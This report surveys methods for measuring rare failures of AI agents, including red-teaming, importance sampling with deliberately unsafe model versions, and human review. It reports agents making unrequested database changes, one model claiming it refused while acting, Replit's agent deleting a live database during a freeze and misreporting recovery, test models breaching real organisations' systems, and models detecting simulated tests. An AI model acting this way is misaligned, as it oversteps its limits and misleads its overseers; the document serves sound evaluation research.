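| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Qwen look almost equally safe in the first column but very different in the second. But the second column is sensitive to grading errors. A language model judged the replies, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would result in 63% of requests having a "harmful" reply. Olmo's much lower figure with the same judge suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, but they may still explain some of the increase between the two columns.

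Running one wording many times also reveals little about how the model will handle the next customer's wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of the 25 versions raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. This is a reason for the shop to spread its repeated runs over many phrasings of the same complaint.

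### Making failures common enough to count

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the replies. They created an unsafe version of each model by steering it to refuse less often, which made harmful replies common enough to sample. They then weighted each reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimates were close to those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

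Reichherzer and colleagues use safety training to derive their unsafe version. A developer who trains a model to avoid some failure can compare the model before and after training to see how the probability of each possible next word changed. Reversing that change, and then continuing in the same direction past the original model, makes the failure more and more common.

One of their examples is a model trained to write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Neither the original nor the trained version typically failed in 2,000 runs. When the researchers reversed the change made by training strongly enough, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. They used the probabilities of those 124 failing answers to work out how quickly the failure rate falls as the reversal weakens, and extrapolated back to the trained model. In 37 of 41 tests, the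 method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The estimates needed up to about 1,000 labelled runs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

This is impressive, but it assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly linearly all the way back. It also requires the word probabilities from both versions, which a company that rents its model wouldn't normally have.

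An unsafe version may also fail in different ways from the real model. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes reads an address out in its reply and sometimes copies it into a delivery note that the wrong customer can see. If the unsafe version almost always does the first, the sample may contain no delivery-note leaks, and the estimate will leave them out. If one does appear, its weight may be so large that it dominates the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, treat this as the central difficulty. They adjust the model's parameters to make the failure common, while checking that the estimate doesn't depend on just a few samples. They used the method to estimate how often particular words appear in the output, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. It was on average over 800 times as efficient as random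 sampling, with training included. The models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters.

A different approach reaches a rare failure in steps. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain the arithmetic in *SCARCE*. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million random runs, enough to see about 100 failures. But a one-in-100,000 chance can be split into five successive one-in-ten chances, which are much easier to measure. The tester runs 20,000 sessions, keeps the 10% that came closest to failing, generates 20,000 new sessions similar to those, and repeats the selection. Five rounds take about 100,000 runs.

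The tester needs a way to score how close a harmless session came to failing. In the shop example, an agent that opened the wrong customer's order and then closed it came closer to failing than one that never opened it. Wang and colleagues learned such a score from a model's internal activity in a study of attempts to get around safety rules. Their estimates depend on what share of users the tester assumes are attackers, and testing before release cannot measure the true share.

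In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the same stepwise idea to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with access only to the models' replies. They estimated how often the models produce extremely long answers, sometimes from as few as 200 runs. They generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure that strings words together, and changing the procedure changed the probabilities. They therefore describe the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

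### Forecasting from near-misses

A developer can also learn from requests that haven't caused a failure yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but it came closer to failing than a request with a probability of one in a billion. Their method uses the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast the riskiest request in a much larger deployment:

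1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in use. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

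The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a roughly straight line.

Suppose the shop's developer tests 1,000 requests and finds that the riskiest one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest one in 1,000 at least one in 10,000. On the line through these two points, −ln p shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

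| Number of requests | Forecast for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | fails 1 time in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | fails 1 time in 460 |
| 100,000 | fails 1 time in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | fails 1 time in 15 |

If the developer ran each of the 1,000 requests once, it would probably see no failures, yet the forecast is that a million requests will include one that fails quite often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Some misses must have been very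 large, because the average error was a factor of about 50.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's word probabilities. A real disclosure could be worded in countless ways, so the shop would have to run each request many times and count the disclosures. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each would cost £10,000 at 10p a session, and would still show no failures for most requests that fail less than once in 100 runs. Fitting the line requires ten requests with a measurable failure probability. In a smaller experiment that did count replies, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest request would fail more than half the time.

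Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when real requests differ from the test requests. They note that a line fitted to only ten points depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test.

### Training a model to fit the forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be badly wrong when the test lacks a rare kind of input. All the scores on the line then come from common inputs, while the worst failures in use come from the missing kind, so the forecast tends to be too low. In the shop's case, scores from customers asking about their own parcels may not help predict failures involving a household in which two people share a name.

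This happened with real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the deployment's worst scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This could make the model more predictable by making it worse. When they trained without a safeguard and without reshuffling the split, the highest chance of a failure on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore allows only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

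In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. About three prompts in 1,000 were especially effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank to about an eighth of its earlier size. Ordinary training to reduce the risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, where an agent crossed a grid full of traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training.

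A model could also get a low score by leaking the password later in its reply, since the score was based only on the first word. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

The improvement applies only to kinds of input that the developer can include in training. The researchers already had the attacks that were missing from the small tests. This training can't be expected to make the forecast accurate for shared names if nobody at the shop has thought of them. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial.

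### Estimating what nobody has found

Good–Turing estimation gives an estimate of how much is still missing from a sample. Suppose the developer collects 50 failures, sorts them by cause, and finds that six causes appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next failure will have a new cause is the number of causes seen once divided by the number of failures, 6/50 or 12%.

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 50 failures at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its cause will be missing from the other 49 only if it is one of the six causes that appear just once, which has a 6 in 50 chance.

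At the tolerated rate of two serious failures a day, 12% would mean a failure with a new cause about every four days. Collecting the 50 failures would take about five million random sessions, and 50 is so few that the 12% is only a rough estimate.

The answer depends on how finely the developer sorts failures. If every failure counts as its own type, the estimate is 100%, and if "wrong disclosure" covers them all, the estimate is zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from unseen types to types with too few examples. Blind-spot mass is the share of real use that falls into situations with fewer than some minimum number of examples in the data. With a minimum of five, the paper estimates it at about 95% both for movement data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. Those figures depend partly on how finely the situations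 were divided, and a coarser division of the sensor data lowered the blind-spot mass. The shop could count its test sessions by kind of customer in the same way, even before seeing a failure, to find out which kinds it has barely tested.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. Red-team findings break both parts of this assumption. When red-teamers find a trick that works, they try variations on it, so their findings are not independent. If the developer's team reproduced each of its six one-off failures once, there would be 56 failures and no cause seen only once. The estimate would fall from 12% to zero, although nobody had learned anything about unknown causes. A bounty that pays only for new discoveries raises the estimate instead, because almost every cause is reported only once. Even if a red team's findings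 were independent, they would be a sample of the failures that experts think of, which may have little to do with what confuses an honest customer.

### Red-teaming as evidence

An attack that the red team can reproduce proves that a failure exists and usually helps the developer work out what to fix, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that a determined search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. The number of successful attacks doesn't give the rate either, since 40 in a week may only reflect how well the red team's search went. To estimate the rate, the developer has to work out what kind of session the attack belongs to, estimate how common that kind is, and run a representative set of such sessions. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can serve as the search step in importance sampling, provided the tester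 can calculate the weights.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts aren't a random sample. A month of failed attacks by skilled people is decent evidence that similar people using similar methods would also fail, but the team may have looked for the wrong kind of weakness. It may, for example, have spent the month writing clever messages when the system fails if two customers have the same name.

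Failures that people cause on purpose don't have a fixed rate. If a certain wording gets the agent to issue a wrongful refund once in 10,000 tries, it will hardly matter among honest customers, but a fraudster with a script can try it 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a more reliable wording appears on a forum, the number of sessions using it could go from zero to thousands a day, and the developer's estimate of p(x) from last month's records would no longer apply.

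## Looking for side effects that the test does not record

Searching for rare failures only helps if the developer notices them when they happen. Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that her £30 kettle never arrived, and mentions that she is staying with her sister at 14 Mill Lane this week. The agent refunds £30 to the right card, but it also replaces the address on her customer record with her sister's. As a result, the shop sends her next order, three months later, to Mill Lane. The test checks only for a £30 refund to that card, so it records a pass despite the changed address.

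The new address is a side effect, a change that is not part of the agent's assigned task. It counts as a serious failure on the shop's list because the customer never asked for it. The test missed it because it was written to check only one result in the database.

Published benchmarks can have the same gap. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) examines EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company in which AI agents do office work. In one task, the agent must stop before making a change that needs a board's approval. Three models made changes outside this task in 20 runs, and the benchmark's checks passed 18 of those runs. The checks covered only two fields, but the agents had edited others, such as the description or the closing notes. The agent's own account can be just as misleading. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the unapproved change but wrote that it had refused.

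In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 publicly documented incidents and classed 53% of them as silent, meaning every measurement looked normal while the system was failing. The true share may be higher, since the collection leaves out failures that nobody discovered.

### Comparing everything before and after

The obvious remedy is to check everything the agent could have changed. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. For the shop, the procedure would be:

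1. Restore a fixed copy of the database and record the contents of every table.
2. Run the session.
3. Record every table again, and list each row that is new, missing or different.
4. Subtract the changes that the task calls for, and any fields that change every time, such as the time of the last update.
5. Inspect whatever is left.

The kettle session would leave this list:

| Change in the database | Expected? |
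|---|---|
| New refund of £30 to the original card | Yes |
| Order status changed from "sent" to "refunded" | Yes |
| New time of last update on the customer record | Ignored |
| Customer's address changed to 14 Mill Lane | No |

In *Agent-Diff*, any unexplained change fails the run, so the result depends on how carefully somebody has written the list of expected changes. If the list omits the loyalty points that the shop takes back after a refund, every correct refund will look like a failure. If it allows any change to the customer's record, the new address will pass.

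This comparison also helps with the shortage of human reviewers, because a program can run it on all 300,000 sessions. If it finds something unexplained in one session in 100, people need to read only 3,000 sessions, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

Comparing snapshots of the database still misses some failures inside it. An agent that opens another customer's record and reads out the address changes nothing, so the two snapshots match. They also match if the agent changes an address and then changes it back, even if the warehouse printed a label in between. The developer therefore needs a log of every record the agent opened and every change it made, as well as the snapshots.

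The comparison program also needs testing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a checker that carried out the correct solution in the database to see what the result should look like, then did not undo it. If a failed run was scored again, the checker could find the database correct. The shop could catch this bug by scoring some runs twice, and catch others by planting a wrong address to see whether the program reports it.

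### How often agents make unrequested changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects using 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, a program compares the changes the agent made with a list of changes the user authorised. The requests are innocent, but each contains a trap. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

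Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, the agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Success at the task was a poor guide to which models did so:

| Model | Achieved the goal | Made an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure is somewhat inflated because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. The benchmark counts the goal of those tasks as achieved whatever the agent does. Without them, the share falls to 4.1%. Even the lower figure does not predict the rate in ordinary work, because every task contains a trap and newer models may do better. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise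 Automation* (2026) audited the requests that agents sent to business software during simple tasks and found that unintended changes were rare.

The unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the agent worked with linked records, such as a series of meetings or a ticket connected to an email, as when it worked with isolated ones. This should worry the shop more, because its records of orders, payments, addresses and households are all linked.

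Running each task once would miss many of these changes. Khurdi ran 20 tasks repeatedly on nine models, and no model did damage in every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes produced damage, a single run did no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a tester would need about 18 runs of that task for a 95% chance of seeing the damage. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither certain nor very rare, but the shop is looking for something much rarer.

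### The database deleted in July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's rollback did recover it, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026).

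A freeze makes the before-and-after comparison simple because any change is a failure. Kaya and colleagues include such a test, in which they tell the agent that nothing may change until Monday and ask only how many orders were cancelled. But 300 clean runs of a test like this would only put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. Nobody has published how many sessions Replit's agent had completed safely during freezes, so outsiders can't tell whether a test of that size would have exposed the problem.

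Checking the agent's permissions would have revealed the danger more reliably, since an agent can delete the live database only if it can write to it. Replit's chief executive announced afterwards that the company would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback (SFist, 2025).

The third useful check is to delete a copy of the database on purpose and restore it. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback, so a developer can't rely on an agent's claims about what can be recovered. Kaya and colleagues describe two similar deletions in 2026, and in all three cases the data survived in a place the agent could not reach. The shop's ability to undo a mistake also matters when it decides whether to release the agent.

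### Effects outside the snapshots

The comparison covers only what the tester records. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications and analytics out of their copies of office services because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for measuring whether an agent completes its tasks, but it leaves some effects on other people out of the test. If the shop's system automatically sends each new address to a courier, a test without the courier won't show where the parcel would have gone.

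For agents that operate a whole computer, the tester would have to record far more than a database. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists unintended effects such as stopping a running program, filling the disk, changing network settings and sending a message to the wrong person. Testers often can't write all of these into a scoring guide in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a separate pass over each finished run that looks only for things the user didn't request, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

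Effects on people may leave no record. Suppose the agent tells a customer to throw away a faulty kettle, and the shop later refuses her refund because she can't return it. The database looks the same as it would after good advice.

Other effects appear only later, or only when harmless changes add up. For example, the agent may add the note "refund dispute" to a customer's record after each complaint, while the shop's fraud filter blocks anyone with three such notes. Each note is accurate, and a tester might list it as an expected change. But after a few months, the filter starts to block honest customers who have had repeated problems with deliveries.

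Restoring the database after every session keeps the tests independent, but it also prevents testers from seeing this happen. The developer should also run some long sequences without restoring the database, such as a simulated year with the same customers, and not count them as independent tests.

### Trying to define side effects in general

Writing a list of permitted changes for every task is laborious, so researchers have looked for a definition of side effects that works without one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains that a designer who gives an agent an objective about one task implicitly makes it indifferent to everything else. A cleaning robot whose objective covers only cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it.

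The usual proposal is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for disturbing its surroundings. In the notation of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure, and each choice can go wrong.

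If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person can't eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. In another simulation, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back and lets it break. An agent in the shop would have the same reason to issue a refund and then cancel it.

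Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and count its later consequences. This removes the incentive to undo good work, but it can also remove the incentive to undo harmful actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If wind through the open door would later knock over a vase, the agent is penalised as soon as it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it.

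To measure the difference, Krakovna and colleagues use *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, and R(s, x) is between 0 and 1 and shows how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. Take a room with three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight states. While all three are intact, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase puts four states permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 7/8. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the others. Khurdi's severity ratings have a related weakness. One run wrongly reassigned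 189 cases and was still rated "low", because the rating depends on the kind of change but not the number of changes.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed *attainable utility*, a measure that replaces the possible states with a set of other goals. For each goal, the designer calculates how well the agent could do from the current state and from the baseline, then averages the absolute differences across the goals. If one of the goals is to deliver the customer's next order, overwriting her address lowers the agent's score on that goal. The measure also penalises gains, which discourages an agent from acquiring abilities that its task doesn't need.

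Both measures are hard to use in practice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that a simple calculation of reachability covers every pair of states. A database with only twenty yes-or-no fields has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing is a dangerous baseline for an agent driving a car. They also note that the penalty may stop the agent from acting at all in a world where small actions have large consequences.

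They also object that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is bad. This seems the most serious problem for the shop. A measure based on the database would penalise a correct refund, because it moves money irreversibly, but ignore the disclosure of a woman's new address to a violent former partner, because it changes nothing in the database. Attainable utility could capture the disclosure if one of the goals were that she can live undisturbed, but somebody would have to think of that goal, so the designer would again be relying on a list.

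Later work has eased some of the practical difficulties. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that a single additional goal, learned automatically, was enough to discourage side effects in complex simulated environments. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent runs and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur, though someone still has to define a violation. The 2026 benchmarks of office agents mostly avoid the general question by listing the permitted changes for each task.

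### Sealed tests and live systems

A test can show what an agent would do to the outside world only by letting it act on live systems. Agents did act on real systems in several test runs in 2026.

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. An outside partner's test environment should have been sealed, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the access.

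Only six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of them. The full review also missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Its testing before release had not revealed any misbehaviour this serious.

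In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in which it had deliberately allowed internet access to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them aimed at real people, though AISI found no resulting harm. In both cases the testers had given the models hacking tasks and switched off safeguards that the public versions have, so these rates can't be applied to a shop's refund agent.

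Comparing the test environment before and after the test would not have shown what happened outside it. AISI discovered its incident because security staff noticed unusual data leaving the network. Testers should therefore record outgoing traffic along with the database.

Anthropic's follow-up also shows the limits of sealed tests. When the company rebuilt one of the situations as a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the model in the original incident. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the results mean for real systems.

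Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules the company has since adopted. Cybersecurity tests run in a sealed environment by default, and testers verify the seal before each evaluation. The instructions state which systems the model may touch, and a monitor ends any run that goes beyond them. Anthropic allows internet access only after considering whether testers can reliably detect and stop such a run. These rules put safety ahead of realism, which seems reasonable for tests of hacking. However, a model may more easily recognise a sealed environment as a test.

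The shop's problem is easier because its agent deals with only a few outside services. The developer can replace the courier with a simulation, use test cards that move no money, and connect the agent to a mail server that stores every message and delivers none. If the agent tries to send a customer's address to a stranger, the developer can find the attempt in the stored messages, but can't learn from them what the stranger would have done with the address.

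## Having people review the outputs

A stored email containing a customer's address helps the developer only if somebody recognises it as a disclosure. Many developers rely on people for such judgements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Reading the 300,000 transcripts of the shop's test at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. A team of 20 full-time reviewers would need more than eight months, and the developer would probably have changed the agent by then. Even with AI tools, people can read only some of the transcripts.

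### Choosing which transcripts to read

Suppose the developer can pay for 1,000 hours of reading, enough to review a random sample of 12,000 transcripts, or 4% of the total. If the reviewers miss nothing and find no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of one in 4,000 for the failure rate. At the tolerated rate, the 300,000 sessions would include three serious failures on average, and the sample would have only an 11.5% chance of containing any of the three.

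In risk-based sampling, reviewers read the sessions where failures seem likely, such as those where the agent changed an address or opened more than one customer's record. They will probably find more failures in the same amount of time, but they don't read any of the sessions that looked harmless, so a clean result is no evidence that those sessions were free of failures.

With escalation, a program or the agent itself passes a session to a person when something looks wrong. Nobody reads the sessions in which the agent made a mistake without setting off a warning. The workload also depends heavily on how well the warnings match the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 300,000 sessions,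 that difference would add 2,400 hours to the shop's review work. Even then, 76% is far below the reliability the shop needs.

As with the test budget, the developer could reasonably combine these methods, with perhaps 700 hours for risky and escalated sessions and 300 for a random sample.

Programmers already face a similar shortage of reviewers. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", which somebody else is supposed to review before it takes effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes made without AI. The drop could reflect better code or less attention from reviewers.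 In a different set of projects, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review.

### Correcting for missed failures

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. Let s be their sensitivity, the share of real failures they catch. If the agent fails in a share p of sessions, a reviewer reports a failure in a share ps. The chance that n reviews all come back clean is therefore (1 − ps)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05, as before, gives ps ≈ 3/n, and so

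p ≈ 3/(ns)

If reviewers catch 60% of failures, 300,000 clean reviews support a limit of one in 60,000 instead of one in 100,000. The developer can make up the difference only with more reading:

| Share of failures caught | Limit after 300,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed to claim 1 in 100,000 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 60% | 1 in 60,000 | 500,000 | 41,700 hours |
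| 40% | 1 in 40,000 | 750,000 | 62,500 hours |
| 27% | 1 in 27,000 | 1.1 million | 92,600 hours |

The formula also assumes that s is the same for every kind of failure. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of failures overall because they always spot a wrong refund and never spot a disclosure. Their 300,000 clean reviews would then put an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the rate of wrong refunds, but no bound on the rate of disclosures. The agent could be giving out addresses in one session in 1,000, which is 200 times a day, and the reviewers would still report no failures.

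### How much people catch in AI-generated work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

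Reviewers went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

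The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task. If all the shop's failures were as hard to spot as the defects in the 8% task, 300,000 clean reviews would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 8,000. The trial's results may not apply well to the shop. Two thirds of the agent's solutions contained at least one defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than the shop's reviewers would. On the other hand, at least one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

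Catch rates were somewhat higher in a smaller trial, in which people came back to an agent's finished work and judged whether its answer was right. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 participants eight answers each, half of them wrong. For four answers, participants saw the usual log of steps and screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had marked as met. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They found errors faster with the list, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it.

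Reviewers also raise false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, people reading 300,000 of the shop's transcripts, three of which contained serious failures, would catch one or two of the failures and wrongly flag about 30,000 transcripts. Rechecking the flagged transcripts would take another 2,500 hours.

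People are no better at checking each other's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which scientific reviewers read papers containing planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only a little.

### Why people miss failures

One reason reviewers miss failures is that failures are rare. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

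People are even more likely to miss rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in an airport security game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The shop's tolerated failure rate is 150 times lower than 0.15%. At that rate, a full-time reviewer reading random transcripts would come across one serious failure every four or five years.

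*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people remained about as able to tell them from other things, but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. This shift towards caution was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. The shop's reviewers would get little such feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller. The true effect may also be smaller than the published average, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. All this research is about looking at images, so it is only indirect evidence about reading transcripts.

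People also stop checking a system that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias or over-reliance. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In their trial, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure by the agent. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence, but the shop's reviewers would see thousands of correct sessions in a row.

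*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Labelling the code as AI-written made no clear difference. Yet in Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they demanded more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. Reviewers' descriptions of their own caution may therefore be a poor guide to what they do.

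Reading more slowly might help. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. But if the shop's reviewers took ten minutes over each transcript instead of five, they would read half as many. They would then have to catch more than twice the share of failures to improve the limit on the failure rate, which is impossible if they already catch 60%. Extra time is better spent on the kinds of failure that quick readers miss altogether.

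### Work beyond the reviewer's skill

Reviewers can't see some failures if they don't know enough about the work. In the same trial, people who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Knowledge of the work itself mattered, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

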